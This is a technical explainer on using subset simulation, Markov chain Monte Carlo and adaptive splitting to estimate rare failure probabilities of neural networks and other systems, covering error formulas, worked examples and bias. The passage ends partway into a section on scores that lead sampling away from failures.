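# Subset simulation and genetic algorithms for estimating rare failure probabilities in machine-learning systems

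## What is a rare failure probability, and why is it hard to measure?

Subset simulation is a method for estimating the probability of events so rare that an ordinary random sample would probably contain none of them. Reliability engineers use it to estimate, for example, how likely a building is to fail in an earthquake. Since 2018, researchers have also applied versions of it to neural networks. A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that improves a population of candidate solutions by selecting, recombining and altering them. People who test machine-learning systems use subset simulation to estimate how often a model fails, and genetic algorithms to look for its worst failure.

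Rare failures matter because models run far more often in use than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Suppose a model fails on one query in a million. A test of a thousand queries then has a 99.9% chance of showing no failure, while a billion queries in deployment produce about a thousand failures a day, even if they are the same kind of queries as in the test. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call an event rare if its probability is roughly $10^{-3}$ or less. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$.

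### Defining the probability

An image classifier, for example, computes one number (a logit) for each class and returns the class with the largest logit. If we add a little random noise to every pixel of a cat photograph that it classifies correctly, how often does its answer change?

To make that question exact, a tester must first define "random" by choosing an *input distribution*, the probability distribution that the tester assumes inputs come from. Here it is uniform over a *norm ball*, the set of all images within a given distance of the original. Distance is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 8/255 contains every image in which no value has changed by more than about 0.03. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions.

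The *failure event* is the set of inputs on which the model does what it must not do. In the example, it is the set of all images in the ball that the classifier no longer labels a cat. These images may form one region or many scattered ones. We don't know in advance where they are, and for a large network the practical way to check whether a particular image is in the set is to run the model on it.

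A run gives more than a yes or no, however. A *score function* is a number, computed from the model's behaviour, that rises as an input comes closer to failure and reaches a set threshold at failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use the gap between the best wrong class and the right one,

$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c} \; z_i(x) - z_c(x),$$

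where $z_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ and $c$ is the class of the original image. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and its nearest rival "fox" has 5, the score is −4. Noise that moves the two logits to 7 and 6 brings the score to −1. At 0 the classes tie, and Webb and colleagues count that and everything above it as failure. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, a paper on whether explanations of image classifiers survive small perturbations, take the same gap between class probabilities instead of logits, which changes its size but never its sign.

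The *failure probability* is the chance that a draw from the input distribution lands in the failure event. Write $q(x)$ for the density of the input distribution, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for the indicator, which equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Then

$$p = P\big(s(X) \ge 0\big) = \int \mathbf{1}[s(x) \ge 0]\; q(x)\, dx .$$

When $q$ is uniform, $p$ is simply the fraction of the ball's volume that the failure event fills.

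Almost none of this depends on the inputs being images. For cars and aircraft, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, as a common measure of safety; with its sign reversed, it serves as a score. Parulekar and Liu draw a text from a specified distribution and check whether the model ranks a particular token, a word or fragment of a word, as the most likely to come next. Here $s$ is that token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Sometimes the score is a learned approximation. In one case in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), a neural network learns to recognise the inputs that lead to a crash. The resulting probability is that of drawing an input the network classifies as a crash,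 and those inputs may differ from the ones that really lead to crashes.

The tester chooses the input distribution, and a different choice can change the failure probability a great deal, so a network has no single failure probability. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 image classifiers, added noise to the inputs of a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Uniform noise at a radius of 0.12 made the network fail on 52.9% of draws around images that it had classified correctly. Gaussian noise at the same radius raised this to 69.4%, and uniform noise at a radius of 0.03 lowered it to 2.4%.

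They are also averages over many photographs, each with its own ball and its own $p$. At the 0.03 radius, about 90% of the images failed on at most 1% of their draws, so most of the failures must have come from the other 10%.

### The cost of counting

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is *simple Monte Carlo*: draw $N$ independent inputs, run the model on each, and report the fraction that fail. Its accuracy takes only a few lines to derive. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if draw $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The mean of $Z_i$ is $p$. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the mean of $Z_i^2$ is also $p$, which makes the variance $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent draws divides the variance by $N$. The *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore

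$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} .$$

Solving for the number of runs gives $N = (1-p)/(p\,\delta^2)$, or approximately $1/(p\,\delta^2)$ when $p$ is small. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and a relative error of 10%, that is $1/(10^{-6} \times 0.01) = 10^8$, or a hundred million runs of the model. On average, only $pN = 100$ of those runs fail. The 10% error is one standard deviation, so about one estimate in three will be off by more than that.

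How long this takes depends on the model. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million runs of a network with roughly two million parameters. At that rate:

| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Time at 5 million runs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^5$ | about a minute |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^7$ | 2 hours |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^8$ | 20 hours |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{11}$ | more than 2 years |

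Those times are for a single photograph on 2018 hardware. In the same paper, 5 billion runs of a much smaller network took about twenty minutes. Newer chips are faster, but with a hundredfold speed-up, the same running time can only measure a $p$ 100 times smaller.

Simple Monte Carlo is still a useful method. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal $p$ on average. Beck and Zuev also stress that its error formula does not include the number of dimensions or the shape of the failure event. For the same $p$, an input with 3,072 pixel values therefore needs no more samples than an input with one, and a failure region with a fractal boundary needs no more than a box. Wherever failures are common enough to count, simple Monte Carlo is the natural standard for checking more complex methods.

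Suppose the failure probability is $p = 10^{-6}$ and the tester can do only $N = 100{,}000$ runs. About nine times in ten, no run fails and the estimate is exactly zero. If one run fails, the estimate is $10^{-5}$, which is ten times too high, so no possible result is close to $p$. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) gives the general result that as $pN$ shrinks towards zero, the chance of missing any fixed relative-error target tends to one.

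Observing no failures still puts an upper limit on $p$. Beck and Zuev describe a Bayesian approach that starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely. After $N$ draws without a failure, there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below roughly $3/N$. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 points around each image, so finding no failures for one image is compatible with a failure probability of almost 3%. Their averages over thousands of images are far more precise, but 100 points are far too few to measure a rare failure probability for an individual image.

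One common remedy is importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution that produces failures more often and then weights each result to correct for the change. The method depends on choosing that distribution well. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal choice is the input distribution restricted to the failure event, but that writing down its density requires already knowing $p$. Webb and colleagues reject the approach for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

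A tester who only counts failures records the same 0 for a draw that scores −4 and a draw that scores −0.1, although the second almost failed. Keeping the scores lets the tester guide later draws towards failure instead of waiting for one to fail by chance. This can serve two different purposes.

### How probable, and how bad

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes questions about extremes from questions about probability for classifiers. Questions about extremes include whether the ball contains any failing input, how large the ball can grow before it contains one, and which input in it produces the highest loss (the quantity that training tries to make small). Asking what proportion of inputs in the ball fail is a question about probability. *Worst-case evaluation* means measuring the most severe failure in a region, whatever its probability.

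A model's accuracy under random noise can be very different from its accuracy under attack. With uniform noise at a radius of 0.03, the ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench kept its correct answer on 97.6% of draws. Under AutoAttack, a collection of algorithms that search for a harmful perturbation, its accuracy was 0.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version trained on deliberately harmful perturbations, which kept its correct answer on 99.6% of the random draws. Its accuracy was 46.3% under AutoAttack and 83.8% on clean images.

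A simplified calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose the score responds linearly to noise and equally to each of the $d$ pixel values, and each value can move by at most $r$. An attacker who moves every value by $r$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by an amount proportional to $d\,r$. Random changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their combined effect is proportional to only $r\sqrt{d/3}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{3d}$, which is 96 for 3,072 values. If an attacker could make an image fail with half the permitted noise, that image is 48 standard deviations from failing by chance. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation shows how little random noise may reveal about the worst case in high dimensions.

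Worst-case accuracy can also be a poor guide to how often a network fails. Zhang and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on images with random noise. Its accuracy under strong attack was close to zero, much like that of the ordinary network. But it withstood 70.5% of uniform draws at a radius of 0.12, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary network.

The right question depends largely on who or what picks the inputs. Zhao uses the worst case for security, where somebody is trying to cause the failure, and the proportion for reliability, where inputs arise by chance and the aim is to keep risk below an acceptable level. Webb and colleagues concede that an attacker may find failing inputs even if they form a set so small that its probability is exactly zero. The two cases can overlap, because users who try to break a language model also change the distribution of its inputs. As Parulekar and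 Liu note, that can make a once-rare failure much more common, and an estimate for the old distribution then no longer applies.

Huang and colleagues asked how far the explanation of a classification can change while the classification stays correct, and how often a random perturbation produces a misleading explanation. A genetic algorithm suits the first question because it needs only the model's outputs and can move towards the worst candidate that satisfies the constraints without tracking how probable that candidate is. Subset simulation suits the second because its samples follow the input distribution, restricted to higher and higher scores, so multiplying the fractions that pass each threshold gives an estimate of $p$.

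## How does subset simulation estimate a tiny probability?

Subset simulation replaces one tiny probability with a product of several larger ones. Take a series of events that ends with the failure event, each contained in the one before it: $F_1 \supset F_2 \supset \dots \supset F_m = F$. Any input in $F_k$ is also in $F_{k-1}$, so the conditional probability $P(F_k \mid F_{k-1})$ equals $P(F_k)/P(F_{k-1})$. When we multiply these ratios, everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

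$$P(F) = P(F_1)\;P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

The identity is exact for any nested events. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates it with coin flips. Let $F_k$ be the event that the first $k$ flips all come up heads. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but each factor in the product is 1/2, and a few hundred flips are enough to estimate it fairly well.

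For a trained model, each event $F_k$ is the set of inputs whose score $s(x)$ is at least $\ell_k$, where the levels $\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \dots < \ell_m = 0$ rise to the failure threshold. For the cat photograph, $F_1$ might contain every noisy image that scores at least −3, $F_2$ every one that scores at least −2, and so on up to 0.

Subset simulation only works if the score distinguishes inputs by how close they are to failure. A pass/fail score gives no intermediate events. Rounding can cause the same problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right class leads by more than about 18 logits, the gap between the class probabilities rounds to exactly −1, so inputs at different distances from failure get the same score even though their logits differ.

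### Setting the levels during the run

A tester rarely knows in advance where the levels should go. If they are too far apart, the conditional probabilities are tiny again. If they are too close together, the run needs a great many of them. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, who introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), used samples from a Markov chain (explained below) to estimate the conditional probabilities. In the standard algorithm, the samples also determine the levels. The tester chooses only the number of samples $N$ and the level probability $\rho$, the fraction to keep each time:

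1. Draw $N$ independent inputs from the input distribution, run the model on each, and compute the scores.
2. Sort the samples by score. If at least $\rho N$ of them are failures, go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, set the next level so that exactly $\rho N$ samples lie above it. Zuev puts it halfway between the lowest score that survives and the highest that does not. Keep the survivors and discard the rest.
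4. Refill the population to $N$ with further samples from the input distribution, restricted to scores above the new level. Return to step 2.
5. Multiply the fractions. After $L$ levels, with $n_F$ failures in the final population, the estimate is $\hat p = \rho^L \, n_F/N$.

If failures are common, the run ends at the first sort and the method is just simple Monte Carlo.

A case with a known answer shows what the levels look like. Let the input be a single number $X$ from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let failure mean that $X$ exceeds 4. The exact probability is $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the ideal levels are these:

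| Population | Next threshold | Fraction above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| all values | 1.28 | 0.1 | $10^{-1}$ |
| above 1.28 | 2.33 | 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ |
| above 2.33 | 3.09 | 0.1 | $10^{-3}$ |
| above 3.09 | 3.72 | 0.1 | $10^{-4}$ |
| above 3.72 | 4 (failure) | 0.317 | $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Only 3.2% of values above 3.09 exceed 4, which is less than $\rho$, so the run sets one more level, at 3.72. Of the values above 3.72, 31.7% exceed 4, which is more than $\rho$, so the run stops.

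In a real run, the levels only approximate these values. Keeping exactly 100 of the 1,000 samples fixes the fraction, so the sampling error appears in the level instead. The first level falls at 1.28 give or take about 0.05, so the true probability of exceeding it is roughly 0.09 to 0.11. A tester who fixed the level at 1.28 and counted the samples above it would have an error of the same size. More generally, Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, as the number of samples grows, adaptive levels give the same precision as fixed levels in the best possible positions.

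### Refilling the population

Step 4 is the difficult one. After the first sort, 100 of 1,000 samples remain, and the tester needs 900 more with the same distribution. Drawing fresh inputs and keeping those above the level works at first, but when the level reaches 3.72, only one draw in 10,000 qualifies, so getting 900 samples would take nine million draws.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* avoids this by starting from a survivor and taking random steps. An accept-or-reject rule decides which steps to take, and it does so in a way that leaves the desired distribution unchanged. The usual choice is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule. Here the desired distribution, or target, has the density

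$$\pi_k(x) = \frac{q(x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x) \ge \ell_k]}{P(F_k)},$$

which is the input density $q$ with everything below the level cut off and the rest scaled up to total 1. From the current sample $x$, draw a candidate $x'$ from some proposal distribution $g(x' \mid x)$, for example by adding a little normal noise. Accept the candidate with probability

$$a(x, x') = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_k(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi_k(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$

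If the candidate fails, the chain stays where it is and $x$ counts once more as the next sample.

The unknown probability $P(F_k)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If a step from $x$ to $x'$ is as likely as the reverse step, $g$ cancels too, and the tester rejects any candidate below the level and accepts any other with probability $\min\{1, q(x')/q(x)\}$. Proposals that follow the gradient of the score are generally not symmetric, so they need the full formula.

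Suppose the level is 1.28 and the chain is at 1.5. A candidate at 1.1 is below the level, so the chain stays at 1.5. A candidate at 1.35 has a higher normal density than 1.5, so the chain always moves there. The density at 1.9 is about 0.51 times the density at 1.5, so the chain accepts a candidate there about half the time.

Why does this preserve the distribution? Imagine a huge population that already follows $\pi_k$. It contains about twice as many samples near 1.5 as near 1.9. Samples at 1.9 that propose a move to 1.5 always make it, while samples at 1.5 that propose a move to 1.9 make it half the time. The traffic in the two directions is equal. In general,

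$$\pi_k(x)\,g(x' \mid x)\,a(x,x') = \min\{\pi_k(x)\,g(x' \mid x),\; \pi_k(x')\,g(x \mid x')\},$$

and swapping $x$ and $x'$ changes nothing on the right. Since every pair of points exchanges equal traffic, the population as a whole keeps its shape. Statisticians call this condition *detailed balance*.

Most uses of Markov chains begin at an arbitrary point and must discard a long initial run, called "burn-in", and it is hard to tell when that run has been long enough. Subset simulation does not need burn-in, as Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*. The survivors of a sort already follow the restricted distribution, so every later state of a chain that starts from one of them does too. But the new samples are not independent, because a sample a few steps away from its survivor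 usually resembles it. This makes the final estimate less precise.

### Taking steps in thousands of dimensions

Adding noise to every coordinate at once works well when the input is a single number but very badly when it is an image. If the input has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, adding normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each increases its squared length by $\sigma^2 d$ on average, so the density ratio is typically around $e^{-\sigma^2 d/2}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, that is $e^{-500}$, and the chain will practically never move. Reducing $\sigma$ to about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03, gives a reasonable acceptance rate, but the chain then needs roughly a thousand steps to move a distance of 1 in any one coordinate.

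Uniform noise on a photograph causes the same problem for a different reason. The density ratio is 1 for any proposal inside the norm ball and 0 for any proposal outside it. Suppose each proposal shifts each of the 3,072 pixel values by a random amount of up to a tenth of the ball's radius. Any one value then has only a 2.5% chance of leaving its permitted range, but the chance that all 3,072 stay inside is $0.975^{3072}$, or about $10^{-34}$.

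Au and Beck solved this by making the density decision separately for each coordinate. Their modified Metropolis algorithm proposes a new value for coordinate 1 and accepts or rejects it using that coordinate's density alone, then does the same for coordinate 2, and so on. The accepted new values and the retained old ones together form the candidate, and only then the tester runs the model on it. The chain moves to the candidate if its score is above the level, and otherwise keeps the whole old input.

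For standard normal inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 70% of the coordinates take new values in each candidate. In the photograph example, 97.5% do. Each candidate requires only one run of the model, regardless of the number of coordinates, because the separate decision for each coordinate uses only the known input density.

The proof carries over because each coordinate's update satisfies detailed balance, so the combined update does too, and the level check only rejects steps that leave the permitted set. The proof requires the coordinates to be independent, as they usually are for random pixel noise. Zuev points out that simulations generate inputs with dependent parts from independent random numbers, so the chain can work on those numbers instead.

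Component-wise proposals solve the problem with the density ratio, but the candidate still has to score above the level. Large changes tend to destroy whatever made the old sample score highly, so the chain often repeats that sample. Small changes usually pass but produce near-copies. According to Zuev, a nearly optimal compromise is to adjust the step size at each level until 30% to 50% of candidates pass the level check.

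The right step size also changes during the run. In the normal-tail example, a chain with steps of standard deviation 1 accepts about 33% of its proposed moves when sampling values above 1.28. It accepts only 18% when sampling above 3.72, because most values in that range are within a few tenths of the boundary.

Zuev tested the component-wise version on a sum of 1,000 standard normal inputs, where failure means that the sum exceeds a threshold. He ran subset simulation 100 times with 3,000 samples per level and compared it with simple Monte Carlo using the same average number of samples. For probabilities below $10^{-5}$, the simple Monte Carlo estimates began to fail, while the subset simulation estimates stayed close to the true values. A thousand dimensions are therefore not an obstacle in themselves. But a sum is an easy case because it has one failure region and raising any input brings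 the sample closer to it, which may not be true of a neural network.

### Long chains or several moves per sample

Au and Beck's scheme starts a chain of $1/\rho$ states from each survivor. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, each of the 100 chains contains the survivor and nine further states. All of these states, including any repeats, enter the new population. Refilling the population this way takes 900 runs of the model.

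Other versions separate copying from moving. They first draw 1,000 samples from the survivors with replacement, so each survivor appears about ten times, then apply $M$ Metropolis–Hastings moves to every copy and keep only its final position. In *Bayesian subset simulation*, Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016) describe this form with a single move per sample and note that with fixed levels, both schemes produce samples that follow the restricted distribution exactly.

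With $M = 10$, resampling takes 10,000 runs per refill, against 900 for Au and Beck's long chains, and discards nine tenths of the positions its chains visit. But its samples tend to resemble each other less, because each has had ten chances to move away from the survivor it came from, whereas the second state in one of Au and Beck's chains has had only one. A large $M$ is worthwhile when a single move changes a sample little, as may happen when the score depends on thousands of pixels. Resampling also suits graphics processors, which run a model on many inputs at once, because it moves 1,000 samples in parallel at each step, against 100 for the long chains.

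### How much work the method saves

To see what splitting the probability achieves by itself, suppose that a tester could draw independent samples at every level. For the normal tail this is actually possible, because its formula is known. Each estimated fraction $p_k$ then has a squared relative error of $(1-p_k)/(p_k N)$, the same formula as for simple Monte Carlo. When the errors are small and independent, the squared relative errors of the factors in a product roughly add up:

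$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{p_k}.$$

In the example, each of the four factors of 0.1 contributes 9 to the sum, and the last factor contributes $0.683/0.317 = 2.15$. With $N = 1{,}000$, this gives $\delta^2 = 38.15/1{,}000$, a relative error of about 0.20. The five populations of 1,000 total 5,000 samples. Simple Monte Carlo would need about 827,000 draws for the same relative error, 165 times as many.

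The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. A probability ten times smaller adds one level to subset simulation but multiplies the number of runs simple Monte Carlo needs by ten. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and a relative error of 10%, Bect and colleagues calculate that subset simulation needs 5,400 samples per level and 29,700 runs in total, compared with 100 million for simple Monte Carlo. Their calculation assumes that the chains mix well, meaning that their samples quickly stop depending on where the chains started, and dependence between samples reduces the gain.

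In a test with actual Markov chains, Zuev estimated the probability that two standard normal numbers add up to more than 9, which is about $10^{-10}$. One run with 1,000 samples per level used nine levels and 9,100 samples in total, and gave an estimate of $1.58 \times 10^{-10}$, which is 58% too high. Even with independent samples, the standard deviation would have been about 30% of the true probability. Simple Monte Carlo would need about 110 billion draws to match that.

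Any $\rho$ between 0.1 and 0.3 works about equally well. A smaller $\rho$ requires fewer levels but makes the estimate at each level less accurate. Zuev and colleagues find that, for a fixed total number of samples, the squared error is roughly proportional to $(1-\rho)/(\rho\,(\ln\rho)^2)$. That expression is 1.70 at $\rho = 0.1$, 1.54 at 0.2 and 1.61 at 0.3, but it rises to 4.67 at 0.01.

A run's levels also estimate the scores that 10%, 1% and 0.1% of inputs exceed, so the tester sees how quickly the probability falls as scores approach failure. The failing samples at the end approximately follow the input distribution restricted to failures, so they show what failures typically look like and can help the tester find their cause.

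### From radiation shields to adaptive levels

The idea of splitting comes from nuclear physics. In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation was using random sampling to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. A good shield stops almost every particle, so nearly all simulated particles are wasted. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Kahn (1948) looked for a compromise between many easily calculated particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. Kahn and Theodore Harris then described splitting in a short paper on particle transmission. It appeared in *Monte Carlo method* (Householder, Forsythe and Germond, eds., 1951), the proceedings of a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles.

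In splitting, a particle that gets deep enough into the shield becomes several copies, each with a share of the original's weight. Each copy's later collisions are random, so the copies soon follow different paths without any Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Once the noise added to a photograph is fixed, an ordinary classifier returns the same score every time, so ten copies of the noisy image stay identical until something changes them. Au and Beck's setting was similar. They treated the entire history of an earthquake's shaking as one long input vector and used the Markov chain to alter it. In their tests, they estimated the probability that the response of a simple oscillator or a five-storey building would exceed a safe limit.

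Problems that unfold over time allow either approach. Beck and Zuev describe a version of subset simulation that copies a trajectory when it first crosses a level and draws new random inputs from that point on. This saves some computation because the copies share the part already simulated. But it cannot vary anything fixed at the start, such as an uncertain property of the building, because every copy has the same value.

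Researchers in different fields developed these ideas under different names. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, lists two examples. One is work on "multilevel splitting" from 1999, which treats the copies as a branching process, and the other is Cérou and Guyader's "adaptive multilevel splitting" from 2007. Bect and colleagues also point to an algorithm very similar to Au and Beck's that appeared before 2001, for a problem about resampling data sets. By 2014, Cérou and Guyader treated multilevel splitting and subset simulation as two names for the same method. They mainly contributed theory, proving that the adaptive version converges to the right answer and that its errors approach a normal distribution, which is not obvious when the levels depend on the samples.

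Adaptive splitting can discard far fewer than 90% of its samples at each step. The last particle algorithm, which OpenTURNS dates to 2011, removes only the lowest-scoring sample and replaces it with a new one above that score. With 1,000 samples, every replacement multiplies the running estimate by 0.999. Reaching $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ in the normal-tail example takes about 10,400 replacements, and with independent samples the relative error would be about 0.10. For the same precision, the last particle algorithm needs about 11,400 runs, while subset simulation with $\rho = 0.1$ needs roughly 17,000 if it carries its survivors over unchanged. However, the replacements happen one after another, so a processor that could run a thousand inputs at once runs only one.

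### When the true probability may be zero

The stopping rule in step 2 works only if the samples eventually reach the failure event. A building has some chance of collapse under a violent enough earthquake, but a norm ball around a photograph may contain no misclassified image. The algorithm would then run forever, because it can always set another level from the highest-scoring tenth of the samples, however low their scores are.

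Suppose the score is uniform between 0 and 1 and failure requires a score of 1.2. With $\rho = 0.1$, the ideal levels are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. They approach 1 without reaching it, while the running product $\rho^k$ shrinks towards 0.

The remedy is a second stopping rule. Before the run, the tester picks a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ too small to matter for the purpose at hand. The run ends when $\rho^k$ falls to $p_{\min}$ or below and the latest level is still short of the failure threshold. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $p_{\min} = 10^{-12}$, that happens at the twelfth level. The rule also limits the computation to 10,900 model runs if $N = 1{,}000$ and Au and Beck's chains refill the population. For a system that handles a billion inputs a day, a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ means about one failure in a thousand days, if those inputs follow the test distribution.

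The correct report from such a run is "estimated to be below $10^{-12}$", although software may record it as 0. The ball may contain no failing inputs, or their total probability may be below $p_{\min}$. The estimate $\rho^{12}$ also has a sampling error, about 33% for independent samples, so a run can wrongly report an event slightly more likely than $p_{\min}$ as below the limit. Worse, the chains may have moved towards a harmless peak in the score and missed a failure region elsewhere. Simple Monte Carlo does not have that weakness, but its limit is far looser. After 10,900 independent draws without a failure, the $3/N$ rule gives an upper limit on $p$ of about 3 in 10,000.

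## When is the estimate accurate, and when is it wrong without showing it?

In the normal-tail example, subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level had a relative error of about 0.20. That calculation left out the dependence between Markov chain samples, which makes the real error larger. Zuev and colleagues give the squared coefficient of variation as

$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1-P_i}{P_i N}\,(1+\gamma_i),$$

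where $P_i$ is the conditional probability at level $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the cost of dependence. In effect, $N$ dependent samples are worth only $N/(1+\gamma_i)$ independent ones. The first population consists of independent draws, so $\gamma_1 = 0$.

To calculate $\gamma_i$, let $r_j$ be the correlation between whether one state of a chain passes the next level and whether the state $j$ steps later passes it. For chains of $L$ states,

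$$\gamma_i = 2\sum_{j=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{L}\right) r_j .$$

If a chain of ten states never moves, every $r_j$ is 1 and $\gamma_i$ is 9. The 1,000 samples are then as informative as the 100 survivors the chains started from. If the correlation between neighbouring states is 0.7 and is multiplied by 0.7 again with each further step, $\gamma_i$ is about 3.

With $\gamma = 3$ at every level after the first, the terms for the normal tail are 9, 36, 36, 36 and 8.6. They add up to 125.6, so $\delta^2 = 0.126$ and the relative error is about 0.35. Simple Monte Carlo would need 50 times as many samples to match that error, compared with 165 times in the ideal case.

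A $\gamma$ of 3 is realistic. Zuev and colleagues ran subset simulation 50 times on a linear problem with 1,000 inputs and a true probability of $10^{-3}$, using 1,000 samples per level. The estimates had a coefficient of variation of 0.28, while independent samples would have given 0.16. The difference implies a $\gamma$ of about 2.9 at the two levels that used Markov chains. For a six-storey steel frame in an earthquake, the two coefficients were 0.20 and 0.13. A tester who treats the samples of a single run as independent will therefore report too small an error. The tester can estimate $\gamma$ from the run's own chains and reduce it with better step sizes. For a probability of $10^{-6}$, the best step sizes cut the error by about a fifth compared with a fixed standard deviation of 1.

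The formula also treats different chains as unrelated, although two survivors may descend from the same earlier sample. It assumes that the errors at different levels are uncorrelated too. If those errors were perfectly correlated, the 0.35 would become 0.76. Repeating the whole run and comparing the estimates avoids both assumptions.

### Bias and lopsided errors

An estimate can also be too high on average. Suppose the true probability of exceeding the first level is $U$, but the algorithm records 0.1. This multiplies the final estimate by $0.1/U$, which is 1.11 if $U$ is 0.09 and 0.91 if $U$ is 0.11. These factors average 1.01, so equal errors in either direction do not cancel. The remaining error is roughly the squared relative error in the level's probability, which is proportional to $1/N$.

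*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Bréhier, 2015) describes a version that removes this bias completely under ideal conditions. It sets each level at the highest discarded sample, which makes $U$ slightly larger than 0.1 on average, by just enough to offset the bias. The estimate is then unbiased for any number of samples if the score has a continuous distribution, which rules out ties such as those caused by rounding, and if the algorithm can draw independent samples from the exact distribution above any level. If each level is instead set halfway between the highest discarded sample and the lowest survivor, a bias of about 0.5% per level remains for $N = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$.

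Metropolis–Hastings sampling does not meet the second condition. Bréhier notes that the theory describes the limit of infinitely many steps between levels. Au and Beck (2001) showed that the bias of the practical algorithm is still of order $1/N$, while the random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore halves the random error and cuts the bias to about a quarter. Breitung (2017) objects in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* that such arguments give no explicit bound for a particular $N$, and that the bias could accumulate from level to level.

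The errors are also lopsided. When Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a standard two-input example, the estimates were far from normally distributed, but their logarithms were close to normal. Bréhier derives a similar log-normal shape for very small probabilities in the version of subset simulation that replaces one sample at a time. It is therefore better to calculate an interval for the probability on the logarithmic scale. A relative error of 0.35 then means the true probability is probably between half and twice the estimate.

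### How the cost grows

A smaller failure probability raises the cost in two ways. The run needs more levels, and each level must be more accurate to keep the total error the same. With $m = \ln P/\ln\rho$ levels and $N_T = mN$ samples in total, the error formula becomes

$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,(\ln\rho)^2}\cdot\frac{(\ln P)^2}{N_T}\,(1+\bar\gamma),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average of the $\gamma_i$. For a fixed relative error, the cost grows with the square of $\ln P$, while the cost of simple Monte Carlo grows with $1/P$. These are the samples needed for a relative error of 10% with $\rho = 0.1$:

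| Failure probability | Levels | Independent samples | $\gamma = 3$ after the first level | Simple Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3 | 8,100 | 24,300 | $10^5$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6 | 32,400 | 113,400 | $10^8$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 9 | 72,900 | 267,300 | $10^{11}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | 12 | 129,600 | 486,000 | $10^{14}$ |

The level probability $\rho$ appears only in the first factor, which barely changes over the recommended range of 0.1 to 0.3. Raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the error by about 5%.

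The calculation assumes that $\gamma$ does not depend on $\rho$ and that every level needs $N$ new runs of the model. If the algorithm carries its survivors over unchanged, a level needs only $(1-\rho)N$ runs. Bect and colleagues point out that the best $\rho$ is then much higher, from 0.63 for a probability of 0.01 to almost 1 for very small ones. But raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to the limit of 1 reduces the error by only about 19%, and it requires far more levels, which the computer must process one after another.

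### When the score leads the wrong way

All of these formulas assume that the samples reach every failure region that matters. Breitung's main objection is that they may miss some. Subset simulation keeps the highest-scoring inputs, but the inputs that score highest early on may not be nearest to the most probable failures.

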